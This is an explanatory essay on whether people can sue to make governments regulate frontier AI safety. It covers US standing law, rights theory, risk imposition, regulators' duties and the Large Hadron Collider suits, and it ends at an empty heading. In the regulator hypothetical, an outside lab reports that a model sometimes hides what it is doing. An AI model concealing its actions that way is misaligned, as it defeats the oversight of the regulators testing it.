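# Standing and enforceable rights to government action on AI safety regulation

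## What it takes to enforce a claim against the state

An enforceable right to government action is a legal claim that lets a person or group have a court order the state to act. In AI safety, the action sought is usually making safety rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them) or enforcing existing rules. Governments have many legal duties, but most don't give a private person grounds to sue. Courts also consider who is suing, whether the dispute is one for a court, and what an order would achieve. They developed much of the law on these points in cases about wildlife, pollution and the climate, and people who want AI rules now have to argue within that law.

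Suppose a resident of the United States is ready to go to court to make the state require safety tests before any company releases a frontier AI model. She doesn't build models or work for anyone who does. She thinks an untested model could do great damage to her and many others.

### Three demands

Most simply, she could ask the legislature to pass a law requiring the tests. She could instead ask an agency to issue a rule under an existing law. For example, a statute might give a product safety agency power over dangerous products in general, and she would argue that an untested model is one. Or, if a rule already requires tests and a company has ignored it, she could ask the responsible authority to enforce the rule against the company.

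Courts treat claims for a new law, a new rule, and enforcement of an existing rule very differently. A claimant who wants a new law needs a source of law above ordinary legislation, such as a constitution or a treaty, that obliges the legislature to pass it. If she wants an agency to issue a rule, she has a statute to rely on, and the case may depend on whether Congress wrote that the agency "shall" act or that it "may". If she wants enforcement, she can point to a rule that plainly binds the company, but that rule may leave the authority free to do nothing about the breach.

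What she can demand depends on where she lives, and in late 2026 the differences are wide. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for the most capable models, and California and New York have passed their own frontier AI laws. The United States has no binding federal safety statute for frontier AI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a government review of advanced models before release, but a law firm's note to clients, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026), calls the review "voluntary in form". The framework for that review was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'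 Safety Accord*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress on 4 December. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed. An EU resident can therefore already ask for enforcement, while an American who wants federal tests is mostly asking for rules that don't yet exist.

### A duty, and a duty to her

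A legislature seldom has a legal duty to pass any particular law. Some constitutions and human rights treaties do impose positive obligations, which require the state to act, for instance by making or enforcing laws. A claimant can argue that such an obligation extends to AI, but American federal courts have been very reluctant to find positive obligations in the US Constitution. An agency's duty to act depends mostly on the wording of the statute. If Congress wrote that the agency "shall" issue a testing rule by 1 January, the agency is in breach if it misses that date. A claimant has much less basis for a challenge if Congress left the matter to the agency's judgement. An authority that enforces an existing rule usually has enforcement discretion, which lets it choose which breaches to pursue.

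The state can have a duty without owing it to the person who wants to enforce it. A city treasurer who keeps sloppy public accounts breaches a duty but wrongs no resident in particular, whereas a pension office that fails to pay a pensioner wrongs her. Philosophers call the pension office's duty a directed duty because the office owes it to a particular person and wrongs her by breaching it. The pensioner holds a corresponding claim-right, which is a right that consists in someone else owing her a duty.

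Safety regulation tends to create duties to the public as a whole rather than to each person. A rule that companies must test their models protects the public at large. The authority that applies it answers mainly to the government that set it up, and the legislature answers to the voters as a body. A person is better placed under human rights law, where the state owes its obligations to each individual, or under a statute with a private right of action, which lets private persons sue over a breach of the statute. Even then, the statute may only let her sue the company, without giving her a claim against the regulator.

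### Standing

A claimant who shows that the state owes her a duty must next show standing, which is the stake in a dispute that a person needs before a court will hear the case. If a van scrapes a parked car, the car's owner has standing to sue the driver, but a passer-by who saw it happen does not, however bad the driving was.

American federal courts take their test for standing from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), in which the plaintiffs wanted the government to regulate more. The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior so that projects they funded would not put endangered species at risk. In 1986 the government limited this requirement to projects in the United States or on the high seas, and conservation groups sued to have it cover foreign projects again. Two of their members swore that they had visited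 the habitats of the Nile crocodile in Egypt and the Asian elephant in Sri Lanka, that American-backed building work threatened the animals, and that they meant to return. At a deposition, the woman who had been to Sri Lanka could not say when she would go back, because of the civil war there. The Court held that the groups did not have standing to sue.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, set out what a plaintiff must show:

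- She needs an injury that is concrete and particularised, and that has either happened or is imminent. A particularised injury is one that affects her in a personal and individual way.
- She needs causation. The injury has to trace back to the conduct she is suing over, and not to the independent choices of somebody outside the case.
- She needs redressability, the requirement that the order she seeks would probably cure or reduce her injury.

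The plaintiff has to establish every element, and she needs more support for each as the case proceeds. General allegations may be enough when she files. To get past summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a trial is needed, she has to support specific facts with sworn statements or other evidence. At trial, she has to prove any of those facts that the other side disputes.

Our resident would struggle to show an injury, because no model has hurt her yet and Scalia wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending". Causation is no easier to show, since a company would release the model and her complaint against the government is only that it failed to act. Where an injury comes from the government's failure to regulate someone else, Scalia wrote, "much more is needed", because the outcome depends on how that other party would respond. A developer challenging a testing rule does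 not face these problems, because the rule binds the developer and striking it down lifts the burden. The test therefore tends to make it easier for companies that want less regulation to sue than for residents who want more, although Scalia wrote that it does not bar the residents.

Of her three demands, enforcement gives her the best chance here, because she can name a company and a breach, and perhaps a model already in use at her bank or hospital. If she wants a rule, her position is roughly that of the conservation groups. Her interest in a new law is hard to distinguish from any other citizen's.

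A law that lets anyone sue would not be enough to give the resident standing. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue over a violation, and the lower court thought that was sufficient, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Congress cannot turn the public's interest in having officials obey the law into an individual right for everyone, because the Constitution makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority on this point but left Congress more room in a separate opinion. He wrote that Congress can define new injuries and "articulate chains of causation" that support a lawsuit, provided it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. On that reading, a carefully drafted AI statute could help the resident, though the Court took a narrower view of Congress's power in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*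 (2021).

*Lujan* also makes it easier for people with a right to a procedure to establish standing. Someone who lives next to the site of a planned dam can sue because the licensing agency skipped the environmental impact statement, even if the dam is years from completion and he cannot prove that the statement would have stopped it. Someone at the other end of the country cannot sue over the same omission. If a statute required a public risk assessment before a frontier model's release, the resident would need to be in a position like the neighbour's to use this route, and it is not clear who would be in that position.

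Other legal systems have different standing requirements. Indian courts allow a member of the public to bring a petition in the public interest without any injury of her own, so she could ask a court in Delhi for AI rules on everyone's behalf. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, requires an individual applicant to be a victim of the violation she alleges and does not hear complaints made only for the public good.

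### What a court may decide, and what it can order

A question is justiciable if courts may decide it, rather than leaving it to the legislature or the executive. A judge can decide whether the army paid a soldier what the law promised him, but will not decide whether the country needs a bigger army. A demand for a new AI law is closer to the second question, because it involves weighing safety against cost, speed and foreign competition, and a court has no legal standard for doing that unless a constitution or treaty supplies one. A claim that an agency missed a deadline is easier, because the judge only has to check whether the agency acted by the date in the statute. Enforcement claims fall in between. Whether a company broke a rule is an ordinary legal question, but judges usually decline to decide whether that breach deserved the regulator's limited staff more than another did.

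Scalia treated standing as part of the same boundary. He argued that if any citizen could sue to make officials follow the law, courts would become "virtually continuing monitors of the wisdom and soundness of Executive action", quoting an earlier case. The argument is strongest against broad attacks on policy and weaker against a resident who asks only that an agency do a specific thing Congress told it to do, because Congress has already made that choice.

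The last question is remedy, or what the court can order if the resident wins. If a licensing office sits on an application for three years, a judge can issue mandamus, a court order that an official or authority perform a legal duty. The order can make the office decide, but it will not normally require the office to approve the application. Similarly, an agency that loses to the resident may have to answer her request or produce an overdue rule, but it can still produce a weak one. Mandamus rarely helps against an authority with enforcement discretion, because it applies only to duties that leave the official no choice. An American federal court would not order Congress to pass a bill, and the most she can usually hope for against a legislature is a declaration that the present law falls short, which leaves politicians to fix it.

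An order can also be lawful but do the resident no good. Scalia raised this problem about the foreign projects, in a part of his opinion that only four of the nine justices joined. The American aid agency was paying less than 10% of the cost of the Sri Lankan project, and the conservation groups had no evidence that the project would stop, or do less harm, without that money. A government lawyer could similarly argue that an AI testing rule would bind developers within American reach, but a developer elsewhere might release an equally dangerous model anyway. The resident would answer that her order need only reduce the danger. The strength of that answer depends on evidence about who is building such models and how far behind the others are.

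### When everyone is in danger

American federal courts dismiss generalised grievances, which are complaints that a claimant shares with the public at large and that give her no personal stake. The larger and more widely shared a danger is, the less it sets any claimant apart. For example, a claimant who ended up in hospital after an untested model gave her false advice about her own medicine has a better lawsuit than one who complains that an untested model might help somebody start a pandemic. The pandemic would be far worse, but the first claimant was harmed personally.

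Sharing an injury with millions of people does not by itself prevent someone from suing. *Lujan* distinguishes the conservation groups' case from mass fraud and mass accidents, where each person who suffers concrete harm can sue, and Kennedy wrote that the number of people injured does not matter as long as the plaintiff is personally one of them. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue for information that a federal statute entitled the public to have, even though every other voter lacked it too. Death in a pandemic is clearly a concrete and personal injury, even when many others die.

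The resident's difficulty is that the danger is shared and has not yet happened. Every victim of a disaster would have an injury, but until then she has only a probability of one, the same as her neighbours. The Court has been wary of relying on probabilities. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups argued that they had so many members that some were statistically likely to visit the forest land at issue. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not enough. The resident can fairly say that her case is different, because the doubt in *Summers* was about which members would be harmed, and a catastrophe that reached everyone would harm her too. But she still has to persuade a judge that the catastrophe is likely and close, when experts disagree about both. A court that accepted a small chance of a vast harm would also find it hard to turn away the next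 person with a different small chance.

Waiting is a poor answer for the resident, though, because a court may have nothing useful to order after a large enough catastrophe, whereas it can compensate someone after a bad prescription. Justice John Paul Stevens, who thought the travellers in *Lujan* did have standing, would have measured imminence by the timing and likelihood of the environmental harm itself instead of by the date of their next trip. That approach would let the resident argue about the risk directly, but she would still have to show that the risk is real.

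A lawsuit similar to hers has already reached a federal court, though against a company instead of the state. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Tamlyn Hunt, who had no lawyer, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company put certain safety measures in place. Hunt argued that expertise in AI safety gave a personal stake, according to the case summary in the legal database Midpage (*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court had rejected a similar idea, that anyone with a professional interest in a threatened animal could sue, using the example of a Bronx Zoo elephant keeper suing over a project in Sri Lanka. The Hawaii court found no standing and dismissed the complaint in September 2025, with permission to amend most of the claims.

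## Whether people have a right to protection from risk, and what regulators owe them

A court can dismiss the resident's case for lack of standing without deciding whether the state owes her anything. She may still believe it does, and that officials who let a company release an untested model would wrong her personally as well as govern badly. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about when such a complaint is justified. They worked mostly with debts, promises and property, where it is fairly clear who owes what to whom. Their theories are much harder to apply to a small risk shared by millions of people.

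### Claims, freedoms and powers

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. He complained that judges used the word "right" for several different legal relations and so drew bad conclusions. He argued that a right in the strict sense is a claim, like the pensioner's claim against the pension office. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, Y owes X a duty to stay off.

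Hohfeld called a freedom to act a "privilege". X has a privilege to walk across his own land because he has no duty to stay off it, but this alone doesn't oblige anybody to help him or keep out of his way. In one of Hohfeld's examples, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise not to interfere. X wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, and the owners don't wrong him if they hold on to the dish so tightly that he can't.

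Where no law requires safety tests, a developer has a privilege to release an untested model, and residents have no legal claim against the release. That privilege includes no claim against regulation, so it doesn't oblige the state to leave the developer alone. Residents are free to live safely, but their freedom doesn't put anyone under a duty to keep them safe. Hohfeld wrote that whether a duty should go with a freedom is "ultimately a question of justice and policy".

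He also separated claims from powers, which are abilities to change legal relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of a ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck. A statute that lets an agency issue a testing rule gives it a power over developers, and if the statute says the agency "shall" issue the rule, the agency also has a duty to use that power. A private right of action is a power too, because it lets the person who holds it sue. A person can have a claim without having the power to sue. For example, a four-year-old heir has a claim to the money her grandmother left her, but someone else has to go to court for her.

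### Control or interest

If Congress required an agency to test every frontier model before release, the agency would have a duty, but Hohfeld's scheme doesn't determine whether it would owe that duty to individual residents.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended the will theory, on which a right-holder is someone who controls another person's duty. Hart called her "a small scale sovereign". At its fullest, her control lets her release the other person from the duty beforehand, decide whether to sue if he breaks it, and excuse him from paying compensation afterwards. A lender has all of this control over a borrower, but the resident has none of it over the agency. If she wrote to excuse the agency from testing a particular model, it would rightly ignore her, because the tests also protect everybody else.

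A private right of action would give a member of the public some control over the regulator's duty, and a will theorist could then say that she has at least part of a right. But as an account of legal rights, will theory gives her little support for arguing that the law should let her enforce the duty, because under the theory she has a right only once the law lets her do so.

The main rival to the will theory is the interest theory, and its most cited version is Joseph Raz's. On his definition, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is "a sufficient reason" for holding someone else to be under a duty. She doesn't need any control over that duty. The resident has an interest in staying alive, and so does the baby next door, who can't waive or enforce anything. Will theorists have to deny that the baby has any rights, which is one of the main objections to their view. They also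 struggle to explain rights that nobody can waive, such as the right not to be enslaved.

The theories also disagree about the reverse case, in which a party has a good deal of control over a duty but nothing personal to lose. A statute might, for example, let a named advocacy group sue any developer that skips the tests, even if the group works from a country the model will never reach.

The word "sufficient" in Raz's definition is a difficulty for the resident, because a strong interest isn't enough for a right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man may badly want the lottery to pay out on his wife's winning ticket, but he has no right that it do so. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz doubted that one person's interest could justify a duty to provide a collective good, because providing it burdens most of the population. Protection from a dangerous model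 is such a good. An agency can't test the model for the resident alone, and developers and taxpayers have to pay for testing it for everyone.

The resident could add in everyone else's interests. Raz similarly argued that journalists may protect their sources because the public benefits from an independent press. But Frances Kamm objected that if the public's interest justifies the duty, the journalist's own interest was not sufficient to justify it. The same objection applies to the resident. If the duty to test exists only because millions of people benefit, it looks like a duty owed to the millions together.

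Two newer accounts fit the resident's case better. Gopal Sreenivasan combines the older theories and gives a person a claim when she has as much control over the duty as serves her interests. If anyone could waive the tests, a careless neighbour could waive the resident's protection. She is better off when nobody can, so her lack of control doesn't count against her. Other philosophers build on Joel Feinberg's remark that a right is something a person can demand "without embarrassment or shame". On Stephen Darwall's version, a claim-right includes the authority to complain and remonstrate. That would entitle the resident to more than a polite acknowledgement when she writes to the agency, even if she couldn't sue it.

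### The duty to protect

The danger she complains of comes from a company, so she must also explain why the state has a duty to step in. Henry Shue gave the best-known argument for such a duty in *Basic Rights* (1980).

Shue took a right to be a justified demand that society guarantee people the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats, meaning ordinary, serious threats that society can do something about. He called a right basic if nobody can enjoy any other right without it. A person can't enjoy a right to hold meetings, for example, if anyone may beat her up on the way there. Physical security is therefore a basic right, and Shue argued that subsistence is too, since hunger can stop people from exercising their rights as effectively as violence can.

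Shue argued that every basic right brings three duties: to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those whom protection fails. Protection is needed because some people will not fulfill the first duty. It includes both enforcement and designing institutions so that they don't give people strong incentives to do the harm.

In one of Shue's examples, a landowner grows much of a village's supply of black beans. A man from the capital offers him a secure contract to grow flowers for export instead. The landowner accepts, the price of beans goes up, and poor families can no longer feed their children properly, though nobody has attacked anyone or broken a law. Shue argues that a society which guaranteed subsistence would have had rules to prevent such a contract from depriving people of food.

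An argument for AI rules can follow the same steps. Developers should avoid releasing models that are likely to kill people. The state should make and enforce rules to that effect, and deal with the pressure to release before a competitor does. If a model does cause a disaster, someone has to help the survivors. AI-assisted fraud is plainly a standard threat by now, but it is harder to say whether an AI catastrophe is one. None has happened yet, so it isn't ordinary in the way that assault is, although a supporter of the argument could say the test is whether officials can foresee the danger and reduce it at a reasonable cost.

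Most scholars and activists now sort the state's duties under any human right in a similar way, as duties to respect, protect and fulfil the right, according to *Legal Duties*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights. Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, calls this formula "almost a mantra" of human rights institutions.

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill raised the main objection in *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) and later in *The Dark Side of Human Rights* (2005). If a stranger hits the resident, she knows who wronged her, because everyone had a duty not to hit her and one person broke it. If nobody protects her from a dangerous model, the party at fault might be Congress, an existing agency, an agency that Congress never created, or the government of the country where the developer works. O'Neill argued that until an institution assigns the duty to protect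 her, a person can't tell where to take her claim, and calling it a right overstates what anyone is obliged to do.

The usual reply is that institutions can assign the duty, and that a right can be a reason for them to do so. Raz pointed out that people can know a child has a right to education before they know who must provide it. If no school will take the child, the government can't defend itself by saying that it never told any school to. The reply is strongest in places like the European Union, where legislators have already given authorities the job of supervising frontier models. In the United States, where federal review is voluntary, the resident's complaint would become one against Congress for not assigning the job. The reply is weaker when developers are abroad, since no institution has authority over all of them.

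Some philosophers think that O'Neill's problem can't be solved this way. *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights* rejects several recent replies to it and concludes that there are no human rights to socioeconomic goods, only rights to "socioeconomic consideration". A parallel right for safety would let the resident insist that officials consider her safety when they make decisions that affect it, but it would not entitle her to any particular level of protection. It would at least be clear which officials had to consider her safety.

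### Risk without harm

The resident's case for protection is stronger if releasing an untested model would infringe a claim she holds even if the model never harms her. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) accepted that people have a claim not to be harmed by others but denied that they have a claim not to be put at risk.

In Thomson's main example, D is clearing his land and carelessly throws a log onto the public highway. C walks that way to work each morning, but sees the log in time and steps round it. Thomson thought D had acted wrongly, but could not see how he had infringed a claim of C's. If he had, he might equally have infringed the claims of people who only sometimes use the road, and even of G, who was in Hong Kong that day but could in principle have flown home and tripped. Restricting the claim to high risks didn't satisfy her either. There was no obvious place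 to draw the line, and C might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there was no single harm whose risk D had imposed.

Thomson instead explained the wrong through the law. Dumping logs on the highway is illegal, partly because the danger would rise sharply if everybody could do it. On her account, even playing Russian roulette on a sleeping victim when the gun doesn't fire is wrong because the risk is high, not because it violates any claim the victim has. This is a good case for AI safety rules, but it gives the resident no claim to them. Thomson also held that nobody has a claim to be saved, which would be a problem for a resident asking the state to protect her from someone else.

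David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argued against Thomson that people have a right that others not impose risks on them. He held that this right seems absurdly restrictive only to someone who thinks it is never permissible to infringe a right. A man who will die without a drug may take some from a neighbour who has plenty and is away on holiday. He infringes the neighbour's right and owes compensation, but he acts permissibly. McCarthy treated risk in the same way. He measured the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of a ten-unit harm is as bad for someone, in prospect, as a 1 per cent chance of a hundred-unit harm. The heavier the burden, the more good it takes to justify the act. A Sunday drive is easily justified, speeding normally isn't, and exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent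 almost never could be.

McCarthy's argument against a threshold matters a good deal for AI. Suppose Smith wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. Dumping it in a pond would expose one neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, while dumping it in a river would expose a million people to a risk of 1 in a million each. If only risks of at least 1 in 100,000 infringed rights, using the pond would infringe the neighbour's right and using the river would infringe nobody's, even though the river would kill one person on average and the pond almost certainly nobody. Under McCarthy's theory, using the river involves a million small infringements, which together outweigh the one against the neighbour.

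Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, worries that McCarthy's view makes rights too easy to override. Making toast carries a minute risk of a fire that kills the man next door, so on McCarthy's view it infringes his rights, but liking toast is enough to justify the infringement. Martin Smith also imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger with a revolver picked at random from an enormous set, only one of which is loaded. The risk can be smaller than the toaster's, yet nobody thinks the act permissible. McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in intention, but a man who plays only because a friend has promised him toast is hardly better than one who plays for the thrill. Martin Smith proposes judging risks by how normal it would be for the harm to happen, as well as by its probability. A fatal toaster fire would need a special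 explanation, such as faulty wiring, while picking the loaded revolver at random would not.

John Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, objects to risk for a different reason. Imposing a risk can reduce a person's autonomy even if nothing happens to her, because it takes away safe options. He compares it to a trap laid on a path, where she can no longer step safely whether or not she knows about the trap. Reviewing Oberdiek's later book in the online law journal Jotwell, Kenneth Simons answered with the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could kill the patient at any time, whatever he does, so none of his choices has become more dangerous than the others, but he has surely suffered a wrong. A catastrophic AI risk would be like the sponge, since a resident couldn't avoid it by staying at home or refusing to use AI.

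McCarthy's account is the most useful of these to a regulator because it can treat a slightly risky release as permissible and a very risky one as a serious wrong without needing a sharp line between them. It also fits Anthony Reeves's argument in *Standard Threats* (2015) that human rights largely protect people from having risk imposed on them, rather than from harm as such. If Reeves is right, a government can fail in its duty to protect people before anybody is hurt.

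### Two risks in numbers

Suppose hospitals plan treatment with an AI model that exposes each of 10 million patients to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Suppose a second, far more capable model has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people. Both risk figures are invented.

| | Hospital model | Far more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 10 million | 8.3 billion |
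| Risk to each person | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 83 million |
| Chance that anyone dies | Almost certain, if the risks are independent | 1 per cent |
| Who stands apart | The patients, from everyone else | Nobody |

The far more capable model is 830,000 times worse than the hospital model in expected deaths, and 1,000 times worse for each person at risk. An average American has roughly a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying on the roads each month, and a 1 per cent risk over about 80 years. The hospital model therefore exposes a patient to about as much risk as a month of ordinary travel, while the other model exposes each person to about a lifetime of that risk through one decision.

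On McCarthy's theory, each patient has a weak claim. US agencies commonly value the prevention of one statistical death at around $13 million. At that rate, the risk imposes a burden of $130 per patient and $1.3 billion in all, which a model that greatly improved treatment could justify. If rights protected people only from risks above 1 in 50,000, the hospital model would infringe nobody's rights, even though about a hundred patients will die. The 1 per cent risk is above any threshold anyone is likely to propose. It may also be large enough for the interest theory to support a right without counting the public's interests, because a person's interest in avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is a weighty reason on its own.

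The resident's claim against the far more capable model is just as strong even though 8.3 billion other people have the same claim. If a company exposed only her to a 1 per cent risk of death, everyone would agree that it had wronged her, and exposing her neighbours to the same risk wouldn't make her any safer. Under American standing law, by contrast, a claim can be weaker because many others share it.

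People who face the same risk can still have different stakes. A healthy child has more years to lose than a man of ninety, and someone with an incurable cancer might accept a 1 per cent risk for a good chance of a cure. Oberdiek would ask whether any person, weighing her own gains and losses, could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the activity. The healthy child seems to have the best grounds for rejecting it. Oberdiek's answer to people who gain nothing from a risky practice, such as Amish farmers who don't use modern transport, is that they benefit from being able to impose similar risks themselves. That answer works for driving, but not for an activity that puts a 1 per cent risk of death on the whole world, because nobody else has an activity that imposes a similar risk.

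Expected deaths and individual stakes don't measure whether people would die separately or all at once. If the hospital model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 10 million patients together, each patient's risk and the expected 100 deaths would be unchanged. Many regulators would think this worse, since a society can cope with a hundred separate deaths more easily than the sudden loss of 10 million people. Dutch guidance on sites that handle dangerous substances has followed this reasoning by requiring an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

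### People who don't exist yet

A rule made now could also affect people born centuries from now, which raises what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a community chooses an energy policy that raises living standards but buries nuclear waste where it will one day be dangerous. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about age forty. The policy also changed how people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. Because the victims have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off.

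Appealing to rights doesn't easily avoid the non-identity problem. Parfit noted that people who owe their existence to a choice may be glad that someone made it, and might waive any right against it. This matters especially on the will theory, which treats the power to waive a right as part of having one.

Rahul Kumar replied in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003) that a person can be wronged without being made worse off. On his view, she is wronged if others don't treat her as she was entitled to expect, and the entitlement can belong to whoever comes to occupy a certain position, such as "a person living near the waste". A landlord owes a safe staircase to whoever rents the flat next year, though he doesn't know who it will be. In the same way, the people who buried the waste owed care to whoever would live above it. Critics can say that this assumes what it needs to prove, since a tenant could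 have lived elsewhere, but Parfit's victims would never have existed if the waste had not been buried.

The problem affects only part of the argument over AI. A disaster in the next ten years would kill people who are already alive, and they can complain in the ordinary way. If a disaster ended humanity, later generations would never exist, so they could hold no claim. Many philosophers think their absence would be a terrible loss, but Kumar's reply can't establish that it would wrong anyone in particular.

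### What an AI regulator would have to do

Suppose an agency with forty inspectors must decide whether a company may release a new frontier model. The company's own tests found nothing serious, but an outside laboratory says the model sometimes hides what it is doing.

The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent would start from the agency's power over other people. A trustee or guardian has discretion to make decisions that another person can't make for herself, and the law requires him to use it for her benefit. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), they argued that the state stands in this relation to everyone under its authority. From this they derive duties to act for the people's good instead of the officials' own, to treat people even-handedly and to give proper weight to their interests. An inspector who hoped for a job with the company would have to step aside. The other inspectors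 would have to consider people with no lobbyist, including the resident, and apply the same tests to this company as to its rivals.

Seth Davis objected in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014) that agencies are too different from trustees for the comparison to work. A trustee usually has known beneficiaries and a fairly definite goal, such as looking after their money, whereas an agency serves people who want opposite things. Defenders of the theory point to pension trustees, who must be fair to both retired and working members when their interests conflict. An agency can therefore still owe a duty to people with opposing interests, but the duty is less demanding, since many different decisions about the model could be fair to everyone.

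Courts have often held that regulators owe their duty to the public as a whole. In *Cooper v. Hobart* (2001), an investor sued British Columbia's registrar of mortgage brokers, alleging that he knew of a broker's serious violations by August 1996 but did not suspend the broker's licence until October 1997. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the registrar owed individual investors no duty of care, because his job required him to balance many interests for the public's benefit. On this view, the AI agency should send its forty inspectors wherever the public danger is greatest, even if the resident's complaint has to wait. The agency would answer to the legislature and auditors for its choices.

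An individual can more plausibly hold an official to duties of reason-giving and diligence than to a particular result, because those duties are less demanding. Reason-giving would require the agency to explain its decision publicly, including why the outside laboratory's finding did or didn't change it, and not merely to state that the model had passed. Diligence would require it to get the laboratory's data, repeat the tests and look again when the developer changed the model. Diligence doesn't guarantee the right answer, and an agency that reaches the right answer by luck, without doing this work, has still neglected its duty. People also disagree about how far officials should act on a danger they can't yet prove, a question Europeans often debate in terms of the precautionary principle.

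Because the agency can stop a product that may have cost billions of dollars, it also owes the company advance notice of the tests, protection for its trade secrets, and a chance to respond to the laboratory's findings. The company can also object to a ban that rests on no evidence. These claims concern how the agency uses its power, and they don't entitle the company to release whatever it likes.

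People who would benefit from the model are easier to forget because they seldom know that they would benefit. Suppose the model would help doctors save 40,000 lives a year and more testing would delay its release by three months. The delay would lead to 10,000 deaths. The tests would prevent more expected deaths than that if they cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 830,000.

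An official who compared people one at a time could reach a different answer. If 10 million people have the illnesses in question, the delay reduces each patient's chance of survival by 1 in 1,000. Everyone else gains protection from a danger about as great as four days of road travel. The agency would be preventing a willing company from helping the patients, rather like a bystander who pulls away a rope that somebody else has thrown to a drowning man. That is more than failing to save them, so Thomson's view that nobody has a claim to be saved does not clearly count against them. The agency may still be right to order the tests, but it owes the patients a serious reason and no more delay than the tests need.

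### Duties without lawsuits

A duty may exist even if nobody can enforce it. Some lawyers doubt this, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the U.S. Supreme Court compared unenforceable legal obligations to ghosts. But Hohfeld's distinction between claims and powers suggests how such duties are possible. A person may have a claim without the power to take it to court, and an official may have a duty that gives no individual a claim. For example, the judges of a country's highest court have a duty to apply the law correctly, even though nobody can appeal if they don't.

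Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal duty is more than a prediction of punishment, because people who accept a rule use it to guide their own conduct and to criticise those who break it. An AI inspector who reads that she "shall" examine every outside report has a reason to do so, whether or not anyone could sue. Her manager can discipline her for skipping one, and a legislative committee can ask the head of the agency why it happened. John Stuart Mill, who defined a right as something society ought to defend, also accepted that society could defend it either by law or by education and opinion.

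Lawrence Sager applied a similar idea to constitutional law in a 1978 article on what he called underenforced norms. Judges sometimes don't fully enforce a constitutional duty because they lack the expertise or democratic legitimacy to do so. Sager argued that the duty still fully binds legislators and officials, because the judges' reasons for holding back concern the courts' own limits. If the state has a duty to protect people from dangerous AI, a ruling that a resident can't sue would not release Congress from it. The plaintiffs in the climate case *Juliana v. United States* later raised the separate question of whether judges should hold back from enforcing a duty of protection.

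## The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

Between 2008 and 2010, several people asked courts in the United States and Europe to make governments act against the Large Hadron Collider, which they feared could destroy the Earth. They all lost, but their suits are still the closest precedent for the resident's case because they also concerned a danger that had not yet hurt anyone and would kill everybody at once.

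The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border. CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory that then had 20 European member states, built it to smash protons together at about seven times the energy of any earlier collider.

### The feared disasters and the safety review

The objectors had three main fears. A collision might create a microscopic black hole that stayed inside the Earth and swallowed it. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would turn the ordinary matter around it into more of the same. Or it might create a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, which could set off a runaway reaction by breaking up protons.

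CERN's management commissioned *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which relied mostly on evidence from cosmic rays. These are particles from space, some of which hit the Earth with more energy than the collider could produce. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed, while each of the collider's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of the collider's planned experiments about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

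This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, but the collider's beams meet head-on and could leave a slow particle behind. Ellis and colleagues replied that the Earth and the Sun would have stopped any electrically charged black hole, however fast it was moving. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to have stopped uncharged ones too, and those stars still exist. The five reviewers, four of whom worked at CERN, concluded that microscopic black holes presented "no conceivable danger".

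### The suit in Hawaii

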